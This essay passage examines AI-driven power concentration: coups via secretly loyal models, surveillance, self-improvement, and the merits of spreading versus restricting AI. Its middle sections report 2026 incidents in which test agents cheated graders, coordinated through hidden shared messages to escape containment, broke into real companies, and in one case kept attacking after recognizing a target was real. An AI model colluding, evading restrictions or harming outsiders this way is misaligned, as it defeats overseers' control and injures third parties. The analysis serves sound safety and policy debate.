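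In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup, even in established democracies. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, leaving nobody to refuse an order. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have run more than 70,000 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, assuming 24 H100s per copy, with each copy working on several tasks at once. Today's models can't run an army or a ministry, but if later ones can, a leader with a large data center will need very few people to carry out orders.

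The head of an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. A secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to new models, because developers use existing models to help build them.

Senior people in a company or government could instead keep the strongest AI to themselves. If it were better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, they could use it to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup. This route depends most directly on having a lead over competitors. If competitors take seven months to match a new model, the people who control it have that long to use it before anyone else has one as good.

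Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse by their own staff, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's drones, a plotter would have to corrupt two of the companies to control most of the drones.

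Checking whether a government has several suppliers is easy. Auditing a model for secret loyalties is much harder, because an auditor who finds none can't be sure that the model has none.

Zuckerberg accepts that he and other heads of AI companies have a great deal of authority over releases. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to check whether each release meets them. This could stop a careless release, but it doesn't cover what a company does with a model it never releases, where secret loyalties and exclusive access are most dangerous. Zuckerberg also controls the company that the directors are supposed to oversee.

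### Governments that abuse a lead

Governments already have armies and police, so they need less help from AI to do harm. One limit on surveillance has been the number of people it takes. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) about each person every day, at $1 per million tokens. It would cost one cent a day to watch each person and less than $60 million a year to watch all 16 million.

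A model doesn't have to be the strongest in the world to do this. The government mainly needs data and plenty of chips, and the holders of the compute have the chips. Some of this work seems to have begun already, as with the Moonshot customer who had surveillance footage from Chengdu.

A government can also use its lead against other countries. It could break into their systems, or threaten to, before they had comparable AI to defend themselves. It could cut off countries that depend on its companies' models. The American directive of June 2026 targeted foreign access in general, but a government with that power could also use it to punish an ally in a trade dispute.

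Giving governments early access to models, as Zuckerberg proposes, protects people from rogue actors but increases this danger. The flaws a model finds can be attacked as well as repaired, and for several months only the government and the developer would have the model. Zuckerberg thinks this would not cause an imbalance of power, because the public would get the finished model without delay. But the government would still have each new model months earlier, which could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency.

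Rival states may be able to restrain an ambitious government with the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. Such threats work only if the rivals discover the government's AI project in time, and they do not protect the government's own citizens.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of organizations unconnected to the tests the models were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face.

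OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Many copies of it were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they left messages for each other in a shared software system and used it to get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

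The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they got it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not raise their scores.

They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The only customer files they reached were test solutions stored in five datasets, according to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They also got into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

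OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

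This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments, had left them connected.

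The models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but it continued.
- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to get further in. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
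- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in how people set up the tests rather than in the models' aims. That seems fair for the newest model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after the misunderstanding had cleared up.

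Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an organization, which Meta did not name. Irregular had failed to block internet access in that test too, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies in May. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July but decided it did not have to tell the public. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

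| Developer | Systems entered | How the models got online | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer's application and OpenAI's own research systems | Got around the restrictions | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | Test left connected | 30 July |
| Meta | One organization | Test left connected | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | Test apparently set up wrongly | September |

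*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's claim that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue. The Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's internal tests, so Irregular must mean a separate incident at OpenAI.

Government testers also had trouble. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were switched off. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorized action on the live internet. None succeeded or did any known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 cases involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another company's models.

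There is no evidence that a model in any of these incidents was trying to take power or hurt anyone. The models were attempting hacking tests people had given them, mostly without the safeguards that public versions have. The OpenAI case is still good evidence against the premise, because the agents got around restrictions meant to contain them while running on the chips of the developer that was using the most compute in the world. Hugging Face could not have defended itself by having more compute than its attacker. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

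### Would several competing systems be safer?

Zuckerberg thinks the answer to all of these dangers is to spread AI as widely as possible. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair the world's software.

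He also doubts that any single AI could be benevolent toward everyone, because people want incompatible things. He would prefer many agents, each serving its own user, and several leading developers whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a company to train powerful models and keep them to itself, because no other system could then check them.

Hugging Face's experience gives this some support. An unreleased model did most of the damage, and Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to respond to the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

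But AI systems don't always check each other. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone but cooperated. One paused because it doubted the attack was authorized, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most of these agents were copies of one model, so this is only weak evidence about how competing models would behave.

The break-ins across the industry are a bigger problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because models from four competitors made similar mistakes within a few months, several of them at the same contractor. Suppose five systems watch for a dangerous plan and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes them all miss it, that figure rises to about 5%, and adding more systems with the same flaw would barely lower it.

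A billion personal agents from one company could easily have the same flaw. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, and that he hopes for as much competition as possible.

### Self-improvement and the value of compute

Zuckerberg himself identifies one way the balance could fail. He argues that once AI can improve itself, any company that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. A system that made itself a hundred times as efficient could then surpass everyone else while using a fraction of the world's compute.

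Counting chips is a good way to compare strength only if everyone gets roughly the same amount of work out of each chip. Suppose an actor has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everyone else. Its share of the world's effective compute is

effective share = (*s* × *m*) ÷ (*s* × *m* + 1 − *s*)

An actor with 1% of the world's chips would have half of the effective compute if it used them a hundred times as efficiently as everyone else. At the end of 2025, 1% was about 200,000 H100e, which is less than Colossus 1 has. With the same advantage, Huawei's Horinger site, which has 81,000 H100e, would have had 29% of the world's effective compute. A gang with 100 H100e would have had 0.05%, so self-improvement threatens the compute premise mainly through companies, states and the AI systems they run.

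The hundredfold figure is hypothetical, and the advantage would disappear if others copied the improvements. Self-improvement might also require so many experiments that only the largest companies could do it. Compute would then still predict which company succeeds first, but that company could leave the other large ones behind.

Zuckerberg suggests that several companies might reach self-improvement around the same time and keep each other in check. The faster the systems improve, the closer together the companies have to be. A company four months behind the leader gets about 70% as much out of each chip if efficiency triples each year, but only about a fifth as much if efficiency grows a hundredfold each year.

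He also suggests building enough compute for both self-improvement and people's own goals, but this may not keep people in control. If the self-improving system had 10% of the chips and they ran a hundred times as efficiently as the rest, it would do 92% of the work. It would then have most of the intelligence, unless companies also used its methods on the chips that serve people.

Zuckerberg does not think an AI that directs its own goals is inherently harmful, provided that people keep the balance of power. He wants companies to watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behavior. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to the recent break-ins and asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something far smarter and faster. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development.

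### The case for concentration

Spreading AI widely could be disastrous if there is no defense against some weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials. Some people would have used them, however well-meaning everyone else was.

If a future model could help almost anyone make a weapon like this, the only protection would be to keep the capability from spreading. Giving everyone the same model would not protect them. Acting early would be easier, because training costs fall every year and a government that waited would have to police more people. This is an argument for letting a government, or perhaps the United States and China together, control the most dangerous capabilities while everyone else uses models without them.

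The earlier example of a billion users, 1,000 of them malicious, shows how good a defense would otherwise have to be. If each of the 1,000 attempts one attack and the attacks are independent, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (share of attacks stopped)^1000

| Share of attacks that defenders stop | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 10% |
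| 99.999% | 1% |

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a small group with a monopoly on the strongest AI would use it to seize power. Wide distribution is then less likely than the monopoly to end in disaster only if defenders stop more than 9,999 of every 10,000 attacks. This comparison treats a coup and a successful attack as equally bad. A coup that people could reverse within a few years would be less bad than a pandemic that killed a billion people, but a permanent dictatorship might not be.

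People who favor concentration therefore have to believe that at least one terrible weapon will be both cheap and very hard to stop, and that controlling materials won't be enough. They also have to trust that law, rivals or conscience will restrain whoever has the monopoly. Some take comfort in the wealth that advanced AI could create. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a ruler could give away 1% of it and provide everyone else with a combined income equal to today's entire economy. But a ruler who could easily afford to share might still choose not to. Equatorial Guinea has earned a great deal from oil, and much of its population is still poor. People who depended on a ruler's generosity would also have no way to force the ruler to share.

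People who favor distribution have to believe that defenses will stop nearly every catastrophic attack or that hardly anyone will attempt one, and also that powerful institutions are so likely to abuse a monopoly that the remaining risk is worth taking. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is some evidence that few people want to do such harm, but it may also reflect how difficult the work has been, and AI could make it easier.

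The better choice may depend on the kind of attack. Distributing compute widely makes more sense as a defense against hacking, where defenders can repair software and survive most failures, than against engineered viruses, where one failure could kill millions.

### Arrangements that limit both dangers

Governments and companies could therefore restrict particular capabilities instead of whole models. For example, Anthropic has proposed offering its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users. Everyone else could still use the same model for programming or medicine, and the people deciding whom to trust would have much less power than people deciding who may use strong AI at all.

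More than one body could also hold whatever remains restricted. A developer could give an early model to testers in two allied countries and report to a committee of the legislature, so an agency that misused the model would risk exposure. But each additional copy makes the model easier to steal, so this works better with three or four holders than with thirty.

Some protection already exists where one company owns the chips and another uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the owners could cut them off if either tried to seize power or lost control of a model. No outsider could cut off the data centers that Google and Meta own without help from a government or a power company. An owner also has to notice the problem. OpenAI's agents were running inside tests that OpenAI had started, so their chip use may have looked ordinary.

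Outsiders need to hear about failures too. OpenAI let METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic was discussing a similar review. Google decided not to announce its break-ins, which shows how much disclosure still depends on each company's judgment. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and put more compute into monitoring its models' reasoning, but it chose these measures itself and could later relax them.

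The defenses Buterin recommends don't require anyone to decide whom to trust. Clean indoor air protects people from a virus whether a terrorist, a government or an AI released it, and secure software keeps out a spy agency as well as a gang. But these defenses would do little against a leader who already commands the army.
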